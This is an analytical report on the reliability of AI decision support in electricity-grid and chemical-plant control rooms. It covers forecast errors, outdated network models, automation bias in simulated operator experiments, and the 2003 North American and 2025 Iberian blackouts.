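Extreme weather can produce conditions outside the range of a forecasting model's training data. Suppose demand rises by 500 megawatts for each degree below freezing, and the coldest day in the data was −5 °C. Below that temperature, electric heaters supplement heat pumps and demand rises by 800 megawatts per degree. At −12 °C, a model that continued the old trend would be 2,100 megawatts too low. Many tree-based models cannot continue a trend, so they would predict the same demand as at −5 °C and be 5,600 megawatts too low. Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, would not solve this if they were all trained on the same mild winters.

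Storms cause a different problem for wind forecasts because turbines shut down in very high winds to prevent damage. Belgium's offshore wind farms have a monitored capacity of 2,261 megawatts, and their operators receive a forecast at 11 a.m. the day before, according to *Day-Ahead Transmission Grid Topology Optimization Considering Renewable Energy Sources' Uncertainty* (2025). If a storm shut down all the turbines an hour earlier than forecast, nearly all of that power could be missing for an hour.

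Fuxjäger and colleagues tested how such errors affect the advice. They made plans that used only topology changes, then changed the wind output from the forecast used to make those plans. They raised all wind output by 10% in one case and lowered it by 10% in another. In the other two cases, they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other half. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, causing overloads that they call potentially disastrous. There were more of these harmful actions than under the original forecast, and the overloads were often larger.

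An operator who saw only an average would know that most recommendations still worked, but not which ones depended on an accurate forecast. Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest adding a test that runs each recommendation against several possible forecasts, which would help identify the ones that depend on forecast accuracy.

The researchers chose these wind errors themselves, so the experiment does not show how large errors become in a real storm. A better test would generate advice from the forecasts issued before past storms and compare it with what the grid then needed. It should also include the lines each storm brought down, since the plans in this experiment had to cope only with errors in the wind forecast.

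### Several outages at once

As the number of simultaneous outages rises, the possible combinations quickly become too many for software to check. A grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single outages, 17,205 pairs and just over a million groups of three. GridOptions, like most such tools, screens only for single outages. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, but PJM had 16 transmission outages at once during the 2022 storm.

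After an outage, the software can take the damaged grid as its new starting point and screen for the next failure. But the prepared options may no longer be safe. A topology that left two lines on each busbar when TenneT tested it might now leave only one on a busbar, so a single further fault would disconnect everything on that busbar. Redispatch also becomes harder because lowering the flow on one damaged route may overload another.

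The contest's outage test covered part of this problem. An opponent program disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agents always had data showing which line was out, which real operators may not have.

### When an outage is missing from the model

Suppose the three equal lines from the earlier example, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 240 megawatts in total. One line has tripped, but its remote terminal unit has frozen, so the model still shows it in service. The model divides 240 by three and shows 80 megawatts on each line, while the two working lines carry 120 each. A recommendation to send another 30 megawatts along this route would appear to bring each line to 90, but it would actually bring the two working lines to 135 each.

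A tool that applied the N-1 rule would reject this advice even with the wrong map, because another outage in the model would raise the flow from 90 to 135. The example therefore applies to a tool that checks only present flows, or to an emergency in which the control room can no longer meet the N-1 rule.

The advice can also pass the N-1 check when the lines carry less power, for example when they carry 180 megawatts and the tool recommends adding 15.

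| | Flow per line in the model | Real flow per line |
|---|---|---|
| 240 MW in total | 80 | 120 |
| 240 + 30 MW | 90 | 135 |
| 180 + 15 MW | 65 | 97.5 |
| 180 + 15 MW, after one more outage | 97.5 | 195 |

In the third row, the safety margin has absorbed the unknown outage and nothing is overloaded, but the grid has no margin left. The next outage would put 195 megawatts on the last remaining line, which could then trip and start a cascade.

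If the model shows n parallel lines but k of them are out, the actual flow on each remaining line is n / (n − k) times the modelled flow. The flow is 11% higher than modelled with one of ten lines out, 50% higher with one of three out, and three times as high with two of three out. An outdated model is therefore most dangerous where few lines share the load, and a storm creates this situation as it brings lines down.

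### Whether a power-flow check catches bad advice

Developers often answer such concerns by pointing out that a conventional power-flow program checks every recommendation. Argonne National Laboratory, where Jin and Kim developed GridMind, says that all the system's numerical results come from tested tools and are verified before the user sees them.

That check would catch a flow invented by a language model, or a change proposed by an agent that a correct model of the grid shows to be unsafe. In GridOptions, the AC calculation can also reveal errors in the DC approximation used for the search. But in the three-line example, the power-flow program would use the same incorrect map as the tool that made the recommendation, so it would make the same error and calculate 90 megawatts.

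In validation, *Grid-Orch* produced the same results as engineers' own scripts because, according to the paper, both used the same network models and calculation routines. The match shows that the language model passed the request on correctly, but it could not reveal an error in the network models.

Live meters on the two working lines could reveal that the map is outdated, since they would show 120 megawatts instead of 80. But a day-ahead tool cannot use those readings, because it makes its plans before they exist. Viebahn and colleagues describe day-ahead data as "usually flawed" and propose, as a future extension, testing GridOptions' plans again on real-time data.

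Ranking can make the problem worse, because a program that searches thousands of options for the largest safety margin will tend to favour those whose margins the model overstates. Suppose a second route, which the model represents correctly, would be loaded to 95% if it took the extra 30 megawatts. The tool would rank the three-line route first because the model shows it at 90%, although its real loading would be 135%. The operator may then see the most dangerous option at the top of the list, with a completed power-flow check beside it.

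## How operators use AI advice under time pressure

An operator has little reason to doubt a recommendation that has passed its checks, and may have only minutes to decide. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output, or the absence of an alarm, over other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the tank level might stay flat while the pump runs, but the operator assumes all is well because the detector has raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to send more power along a route that has already lost a line.

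Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, especially after many false alarms. In the earlier example of a plant with one real event a year, only 9% of the detector's flags were real, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An operator who dismissed every flag would be right 91% of the time but would miss the real event. Training staff to trust the software more would reduce this mistake but would probably increase errors of commission.

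### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator has to handle the hardest cases.

Automation also weakens the skills operators need in these cases. Manual control deteriorates without practice, and operators learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only been watching needs time to work out what the plant is doing before acting. People are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get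 the least practice.

Decision support leaves the choice to a person, so her argument applies less directly. But an operator who accepts good proposals every day for a year gets little practice in working out a plan alone, and a storm like PJM's in 2022 could then require the operator to do that. Testing this would take months or years, and experiments on AI advice in control rooms have mostly measured effects within about an hour.

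### A simulated chemical plant with four levels of support

The most detailed of these experiments used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In it, 92 people worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant by design. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 23 and gave each group more support than the last.

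| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| Prioritised alarms | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| AI | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Two scenarios involved the methanol storage tank. As a pump draws liquid out, nitrogen has to flow in to keep up the pressure, or the tank can implode. In the easiest scenario, the automatic nitrogen control failed and the participant had to set the flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.

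The hardest scenario began with a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and then, during an alarm flood, keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They had about an hour of training before the scenarios. Working operators know their plant far better and have habits the students lacked, so they might gain less from the advice or be quicker to reject it.

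### How the AI reached its advice

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the software worked. Its main part was a dynamic influence diagram, a map of causes and effects with probabilities for the plant's possible conditions and costs for the possible accidents. They built it largely from physical equations. The software looked for contradictions, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic control was on, and inferred a fault from them. It then calculated the expected utility of each possible action:

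EU(a) = Σⱼ U(a, hⱼ) × P(hⱼ | e)

Here a is the action, hⱼ is a possible state of the plant, P(hⱼ | e) is the probability of that state given the readings e, and U is the value of the result, with accidents counted as large losses. The calculation covered the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, and the software recommended the action with the highest total.

The diagram could recommend only a range, so a program trained by reinforcement learning suggested an exact setting. The software showed that setting only if it fell within the range. For the failed nitrogen control, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the suggested value was 5.6. The participant saw the fault, its possible consequences and a list of steps shorter than the standard procedure.

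### Faster action, but no clear fall in failures

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the AI group with the group that had the same on-screen procedures but no AI. The table gives average times in seconds. The first action was switching a control from automatic to manual.

| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, AI | Response time, no AI | Response time, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
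| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling fails, alarm flood | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group responded much faster in the two tank scenarios, although the difference in response time was not statistically significant in the first. Part of the gain probably came from earlier warning, because the AI could identify the fault before any alarm sounded. A good early alarm without advice might have achieved some of it.

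Neither difference in the cooling scenario was statistically significant. The 2024 paper treats shorter response times as better throughout, but *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a reanalysis by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, defines the response time in this scenario as a survival time, the time of the participant's last action before the temperature rose sharply, so longer is better. If both papers used the same measure, as their similar results suggest, the AI group lost control of the reactor almost two minutes earlier on average, though this difference could be due to chance.

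The reanalysis covered 87 of the 92 participants and also counted failures, such as a plant shutdown or a dangerously hot reactor. Adding AI to on-screen procedures made no statistically significant difference to the failure rate in any scenario. In the easiest scenario, almost everyone succeeded with or without AI. In the scenario where the nitrogen supply failed, the AI group's outcomes were less severe overall, so the advice probably had some safety benefit.

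Only alarm prioritisation significantly reduced failures, and only in the alarm flood scenario. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because it was one of 31 comparisons between the baseline and prioritised-alarm groups, and its p-value of 0.034 was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The result could be due to chance. But it is at least as good as the evidence for AI advice in that scenario, and prioritising alarms is much simpler.

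### Mixed evidence on workload

The main workload measure in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' study does not support the abstract's claim that the AI reduced cognitive workload. After each scenario, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower with AI, and the overall index hardly differed.

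Physical measurements gave a little more support. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 41 participants, adjusting most measures for each person's starting level. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group during critical alarms, which can indicate lower mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical response did not differ significantly.

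Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group spent much of its time looking at a different part of the screen. The analysis used 91 measurements from 41 people, so it appears to count each person's three scenarios as separate observations. This could make the difference look more certain than it was. Pupil size therefore seems too weak a basis for concluding that the AI made the work easier, especially since participants did not report a lower overall workload.

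### Whether participants understood the plant less well

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. The researchers had participants rate their own awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario, and also tested it during the scenario with questions about monitoring, planning and intervention. The AI group's self-ratings were similar to those of the group without AI, but its overall score on the test was significantly lower.

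Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the AI, and that those who followed the full procedure took longer but learned more about the situation. This fits Bainbridge's argument. The timing of the questions is another possible explanation. Amazu and colleagues' data description reports that most participants received the questions at set times, especially the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, whereas the AI group received them immediately after specific actions. Someone who has just changed a valve setting may answer differently from someone who has had a minute to watch the result.

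*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues on the same project, reports increased situation awareness in its abstract, but its results show that awareness was lower with AI. The lower score is better supported, but the timing of the questions makes it uncertain how much of the drop came from the AI.

### Participants who ignored good advice

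*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants with access to the AI chose not to use it, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Several did not notice its suggestions immediately, and others skipped important steps.

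Using the AI and the full procedure together could also cause trouble. The AI gave a shortened version adapted to the plant's current condition, so its steps did not always seem to match the procedure's. Some participants took this for a conflict and stopped using the AI. They could lose trust in it without having seen a false alarm or a bad recommendation.

The same happened with advice from a person. In the cooling scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively because the other alarms kept drawing their attention. An AI recommendation to ignore 20 alarms and watch one temperature might well fail for the same reason, even if it were correct.

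### Whether the AI was ever wrong

The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as "ideally optimal" and measured participants' performance partly by how closely they followed those settings, so disagreeing with the AI always counted against a participant on that measure.

The AI revised its advice in two scenarios. When the nitrogen supply failed, it first diagnosed a faulty control valve, then corrected the diagnosis after a new check ten seconds later. In the cooling scenario, it first recommended adjusting the water flow by hand, which could not solve the problem, so it told the participant to call the supervisor. Both are reasonable steps in finding a fault, and neither scenario tested what people would do if the AI kept recommending something dangerous.

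This matters for deciding whether such a tool makes a plant safer. Let b be the chance of success without AI, c the chance with correct advice and d the chance with wrong advice. If a share w of the advice is wrong, the overall chance of success with AI is

(1 − w)c + wd

The tool does more harm than good once w, the share of its advice that is wrong, exceeds (c − b) / (c − d), where b is the chance of success without the tool, c is the chance with correct advice, and d is the chance with wrong advice. In one model from the 2025 reanalysis, the chance of success when the nitrogen supply failed was 86% with on-screen procedures and 91% with AI. Using these as b and c, if wrong advice reduced the chance to 50%, the tool would become harmful once more than about 12% of its advice was wrong. The limit would be about 7% if wrong advice reduced the chance to 20%.

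The experiment provides estimates of b and c but not d, which depends on how often people notice a bad recommendation and whether they still have time to recover. To measure d, researchers would have to give some participants wrong advice, preferably after a long run of correct advice, since that is how operators would usually encounter it.

### Predicting failures from operators' behaviour

In the 2025 reanalysis, Amazu and colleagues also asked whether a control system's own records could predict that an operator was about to fail. This would avoid the need for eye trackers or questionnaires during a shift. Their models used the number of alarms, how many of them the participant acknowledged, how many plant displays the participant opened, and the participant's reaction and response times. The models also used the scenario and support group each record came from.

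One model was a logistic regression, which gives each measure xᵢ a weight βᵢ and converts the weighted sum into a probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

The other was a Bayesian network. In its simplest form, it learns how common each kind of behaviour is among successes and among failures, then combines them:

P(failure | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(failure) × P(x₁ | failure) × … × P(xₙ | failure)

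The version that worked best also let each measure depend on one other measure, because a participant who faces more alarms usually acknowledges more of them.

The Bayesian network was right in 89.5% of cases and the logistic regression in 86%. About 72% of the test cases were successes, so a program that always predicted success would have been right that often. The network identified 78% of the failures, and about one in six of its failure predictions was wrong.

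The number of alarms was the most informative measure in the network, followed by the scenario. This finding is of limited use because the cooling scenario had both the most alarms and the most failures, and more alarms go off as a plant gets worse. The models also used records from the whole scenario, and in a control room much of that information would not exist yet when a prediction could still help.

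Faster reaction was one of the clearest benefits of AI in the earlier comparison, but reaction time did little to predict who would succeed in these scenarios. It was of no use to the network and dropped out of the final regression. Acting three minutes sooner may still matter in a real emergency.

In the regression, longer response times were associated with fewer failures, but this probably does not mean that slower responses were safer. The more likely reason is that response time in the cooling scenario measured how long people kept the reactor under control.

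The two models disagreed about which support worked best in the alarm flood. The table gives their estimated chances of success.

| Scenario and model | Baseline | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply fails, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply fails, regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
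| Alarm flood, regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The regression may show steady improvement from left to right because of its design. It appears to have used the group number, from 1 to 4, as a single variable with one weight, so it could represent each extra level of support as helping or as hurting, but not easily a rise followed by a fall. The Bayesian network had no such restriction, which makes its estimates more believable here. But the direct comparisons found no statistically significant differences in failure rate among the three groups with prioritised alarms, so the ranking remains unsettled.

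Adding questionnaire answers did not make the regression more accurate, although participants who rated their own situation awareness higher were less likely to fail. They gave those ratings after the scenario, and someone whose reactor had overheated would probably rate their awareness lower as a result.

Abbas and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of such predictions. When the software predicts that the operator will fail, it would offer to automate part of the recovery. During an alarm flood, the operator would then have one more recommendation to judge, and might accept it because there was no time to do anything else.

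### Automation bias outside the control room

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment outside industrial control in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

Control rooms could strengthen the first effect. To reject a recommendation, an operator may have to open several displays, phone a substation and work out an alternative, while accepting it takes one click. But labelling data has little in common with running a plant, and a participant in an online task has much less to lose from a mistake than an operator does.

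There is also evidence that domain experts show weaker automation bias on realistic tasks. This is plausible, since an experienced operator can often tell without calculation that a proposed valve setting is wrong. Experience would help least with faults the operator has never seen or with software that searches thousands of options, because the operator has little to compare the advice with. Results from students could therefore overstate how biased experienced staff are on routine faults but still be a fair guide to their bias on rare ones.

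### Explanations, confidence and independent checks

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for automation bias. The formaldehyde experiments cannot show whether explanations work, because everyone in the AI group saw the suspected fault and its consequences. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as easier to understand also scored higher on situation awareness. But this was one of many correlations in a group of about 25 people, and those who understood the plant best may have found the AI easier to understand.

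An explanation can also be accurate and still support bad advice. In the earlier three-line example, a tool could accurately report that it chose the route because its model showed a loading of only 90%, but the operator would not learn from this that one line was out of service.

Stating how confident the software is could help operators decide which advice to check, if the stated confidence matches how often the advice is right. The formaldehyde software roughly indicated its uncertainty by showing only a range when its two parts disagreed. Participants who said the exact settings increased their trust tended to react faster. This calls for caution because "5.6 cubic metres an hour" can seem more reliable than "4 to 7" without being based on better readings.

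A required check could be more effective if it involved more than pressing a button. Participants were supposed to acknowledge each suggestion on the AI panel, but they frequently forgot, and those who remembered could press the button without looking at any readings. A better check would require the operator to compare the advice with information the software had not used, such as a live meter reading from one of the lines or a field crew's report by phone.

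In the reanalysis's regression, participants who opened more plant displays were less likely to fail, which is some indirect evidence that checking helps. Amazu and colleagues had treated opening extra displays as a possible sign of poor awareness. Deciding between these interpretations would take an experiment that requires some participants to check and lets others choose. The experiment should also measure time, because the 2,784-person study suggests that people may accept more errors when correcting them takes more work.

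Giving operators advice earlier reduces the conflict between acting quickly and checking the advice. With GridOptions, for example, TenneT's operators can compare plans the evening before, when no line is overloaded yet. This helps much less in a storm that nobody prepared for.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that would show the likely results of following a recommendation. The display might help operators notice when a recommended action would have unacceptable consequences, but it would share any error in the model behind the advice. They have not reported testing it.

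Some improvements to the screen don't require AI. In the formaldehyde simulator, the button that closed a display and the one that shut down the whole plant were both blue, and one participant pressed the emergency shutdown when trying to close the display.

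## How one wrong output can spread through essential services

Several things usually have to go wrong before a missed alarm or a bad recommendation leads to a power outage, because operators, neighbouring control rooms, spare capacity and protection devices can all limit the damage. Large outages often involve a cascade, in which each failure causes the next by overloading or disabling something else. They can also start with a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several systems fail at once.

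### Four routes to an outage

| Route | Example | What must also fail before customers lose service |
|---|---|---|
| A missed warning lets a fault grow | A detector raises no flag when a line goes out of service | Fixed alarms, operators' own checks and calls from neighbours, then the grid's spare capacity |
| A wrong action starts a fault | An operator sends more power along a route that has already lost a line | The power-flow check and the operator's review, then the spare capacity on other routes |
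| Many systems share one flawed model or data feed | Ten control rooms rely on the same forecast, which is far too low | Reserves in several areas at once, so that no area can help another |
| Automated systems react to one another | Several programs each correct the same shortage in full | Limits on how far and how fast each program can act, then reserves and emergency load shedding |

When the system fails to warn of a fault, operators often have the most time to respond, because the fault may take an hour to become serious and someone may find it another way before then. A wrong action can do harm within seconds, but the operator knows what changed and can often reverse it.

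Protection relays prevent damage on all four routes, but they don't always prevent outages. When a relay correctly disconnects an overloaded line, that line's power shifts onto the other lines.

### From one overloaded line to the next

Suppose four equal lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 78 each, or 312 in total. Nothing is overloaded, so no limit alarm sounds. If one line trips, the other three carry 104 each and are overloaded. The table shows what happens if they then trip one after another.

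| Lines in service | Flow on each line | Flow to remove to get back to 100 per line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 MW | 0 |
| 3 | 104 MW | 12 MW |
| 2 | 156 MW | 112 MW |
| 1 | 312 MW | 212 MW |

The operator could end the overload by disconnecting 12 megawatts of demand after the first trip, but would have to disconnect more than nine times as much after the second. A line that is 4% over its rating normally stays in service for a while as it heats up and sags, so there is time to act if somebody knows about the overload.

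A small error in the software's output can hide the danger. If a tool underestimated the flows by 5%, it would show about 74 megawatts on each line and predict about 99 after an outage. It would therefore report that the grid could survive the loss of any line, and the operator would have no reason to reduce the flow beforehand.

### When control rooms share a model

Suppose ten control areas each have a 1% chance of a model failure during a storm. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more areas fail together is

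P(3 or more) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ − 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸

which is about 0.011%. If all ten areas use one model and it fails for all of them or none, the chance is 1%, nearly 90 times higher. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.1 per storm, so an operator who looked only at its own area's record would see no difference.

Real systems probably fall between these extremes. If a tenth of each area's 1% risk came from a shared cause and the rest was independent, the chance of three or more failures would be about 0.11%, almost ten times what it would be if all the risk were independent.

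Models from different suppliers are not necessarily independent, since the suppliers may have trained them on the same mild winters or may use the same weather feed. Tests by Ghosh and colleagues with manipulated readings showed that different detectors can also share weaknesses.

A shared error also removes the help that areas normally give each other. Suppose ten areas each hold 400 megawatts in reserve. If one area's demand forecast is 500 megawatts too low, it can import the missing 100 from the others. If all ten forecasts are too low by the same amount, the areas are short of 1,000 megawatts in total and none has any to spare.

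### When programs correct the same error

Automated systems can cause trouble together even if each works perfectly alone. Suppose a program detects a shortage of 100 megawatts and adds 100. If two such programs detect the same shortage and act at the same moment, they add 200 and create a surplus of 100. Both then remove 100, and the shortage returns. With three programs, the imbalance doubles with each correction.

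If n programs each correct a share g of the error e, the error after one step is

e′ = (1 − ng)e

If n programs each apply a correction of g times the same error, the error grows whenever ng is greater than 2. A supplier that tested its program alone, with n = 1 and g = 1, would see the error disappear in one step. Smaller corrections prevent the problem, but how small they must be depends on how many other programs are responding, and possibly no single company knows that number.

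### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand across parts of Ontario and eight US states, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a missed warning let a local problem in Ohio grow for more than an hour.

The problem began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the input buffers overflowed. The rest of the energy management system generally kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies, but FirstEnergy's operators received no more alarms and did not know anything was wrong.

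When the main server failed at 14:41, the software moved to a backup server with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. Charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

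Automatic messages reached FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed the fault. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back, and the alarm program was still frozen.

A second tool was out of use at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's region. At about 12:15, its state estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error because its network map still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the map, but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. By then the Stuart–Atlanta line had also tripped, but the map still showed it as in service, and the estimator failed again.

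The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line, which belonged to a different utility, mattered only because it kept the estimator from working. It had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and it took another 20 minutes before a phone call corrected the mistake. The estimator and the contingency analysis that depends on it returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

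### What the operators believed

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. None was above its emergency rating. The first was carrying only 44% of its rating, but its loss added to the flow on the second, which tripped at 88%, and the third tripped at 93%.

The operators had several chances to discover this. American Electric Power, which owned the other end of one of the lines, called at 14:32 about a brief trip and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. Around 15:41, FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was probably on somebody else's system. Taking the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong is a form of automation bias, although the operators also had no wall map of the grid and rarely told each other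 what they had heard.

MISO had received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had tripped, but its operators missed them. They had to look up separately which line each breaker belonged to. At 15:42, a FirstEnergy operator finally told the IT staff that "we've got something seriously sick".

Power had meanwhile moved from the three lost lines to the lower-voltage 138-kilovolt network, where 16 lines eventually failed. One of these lines carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating before it tripped at 16:05:55. Two seconds later, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star 345-kilovolt line. The line had no short circuit, but the relay detected high current and low voltage, a combination that also occurs during a short circuit.

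The Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been avoided if somebody had cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding scheme and did not shed load by hand. After Sammis–Star tripped, overloads and voltage swings made relays disconnect lines across the region, many of them through a backup setting that reacted to overloads as if they were faults. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

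### Silent alarms and silent detectors

The alarm software in the 2003 blackout belonged to a conventional system that entered service in 1995 and had its last major update in 1998. Machine learning played no part in the blackout. The Register (2004) reports that investigators looked for a cyberattack but found an ordinary software failure.

The case shows how a silent failure can spread when people treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that all is well. A learned detector that stopped working without warning could mislead operators in the same way. The Task Force points out that engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's system did not do this. Such a report would have alerted operators to the stalled program, but it would not alert them to a detector that keeps running with an outdated reference for normal behavior, because that detector still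 produces scores on time.

The case does not show how often learned detectors fail, or whether operators would rely on one as heavily as FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarm list. A learned detector might have helped, since the correct readings were available throughout. But a much simpler program that checked whether alarms were still arriving could also have revealed the failure.

Working alarms might not have prevented the 2003 blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of the organisations involved. FirstEnergy had not kept trees clear of its lines or used a simulator to train its operators for emergencies. With alarms, the operators would have had about an hour to act after the first tree contact on the 345-kilovolt network, but they would still have had to decide to disconnect a large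 part of two cities.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The official investigation found that voltage rose too high and generators disconnected themselves to avoid damage, which is a very different kind of failure from the one in 2003.

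Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded line raises it. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, many renewable generators in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, so a fast cut in generation could make the voltage jump.

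Several other safeguards were weak at the same time. Some conventional generators did not control voltage as required. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some reactors earlier because voltage was low during grid oscillations, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Measures that calmed the oscillations had also raised the voltage, though it was still within limits. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators could already switch off at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

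At 12:32:57, generators in Granada lost 355 megawatts of output. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

| | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
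| Electrical problem | Overloaded lines and low voltage | High voltage |
| Time in which the failure grew | About an hour from the first of the three tree contacts to the loss of Sammis–Star | 24 seconds from the first major generator loss to separation from France |
| Role of automatic devices | Relays treated overloads as short circuits | Generators disconnected because of high voltage, some with settings that did not meet requirements |
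| Load shedding | 1,500 MW could have prevented the cascade | Automatic schemes activated but could not stop it |

Disconnecting customers relieves overloaded lines, but the lighter load tends to raise the voltage. Advice based on the lesson of 2003 would therefore have been useless in Spain, and perhaps harmful. A model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example to learn from. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls this blackout the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage.

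Once the main losses began, nobody had time to read a recommendation. Decision support could have helped only before then, perhaps by advising operators to reconnect the reactors sooner, but the panel did not test this. A learned oscillation detector might also have lacked data. Digital Substation reports that there were too few phasor measurement units (fast synchronised meters) for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

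The panel found no single root cause, and none of the causes it names is a learned model. A separate Spanish government inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, according to Enlit World. But the blackout is strong evidence that automatic devices can bring down a grid by reacting to one another, even when they follow simple, fixed rules. One inverter company also reported that units of less than a megawatt, such as household solar panels, had tripped. Many small devices with similar settings can switch off at once, with the same effect as losing a large power station.

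### RAND's simulations of a grid with more AI

Evidence about how learned systems might react to one another comes mostly from models. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, simulated what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. They published the study, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, as a working paper without formal peer review.

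The simulation is a game between operators of power plants, who pay to generate electricity, and load aggregators, who earn money by supplying it to customers. The combined result is

Φ = Σ U − Σ C − λ |D − G|

where U is each aggregator's benefit, C each generator's cost, D total demand including losses and G total generation. The large number λ makes any mismatch between demand and generation expensive. At each step, the program picks one operator at random to change its plan, unless a communication fault has cut that operator off.

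An operator usually chooses the best option, but sometimes makes a worse choice. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = e^(T u(a)) / Σ e^(T u(a′))

where u is the payoff and the sum covers every available action. A higher T makes the best option more likely. In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose from all possible actions, while those without it could make only small changes to their current plan. Tapia and colleagues tested one, three, six, ten and twelve AI users of each type, as well as six of only one type, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

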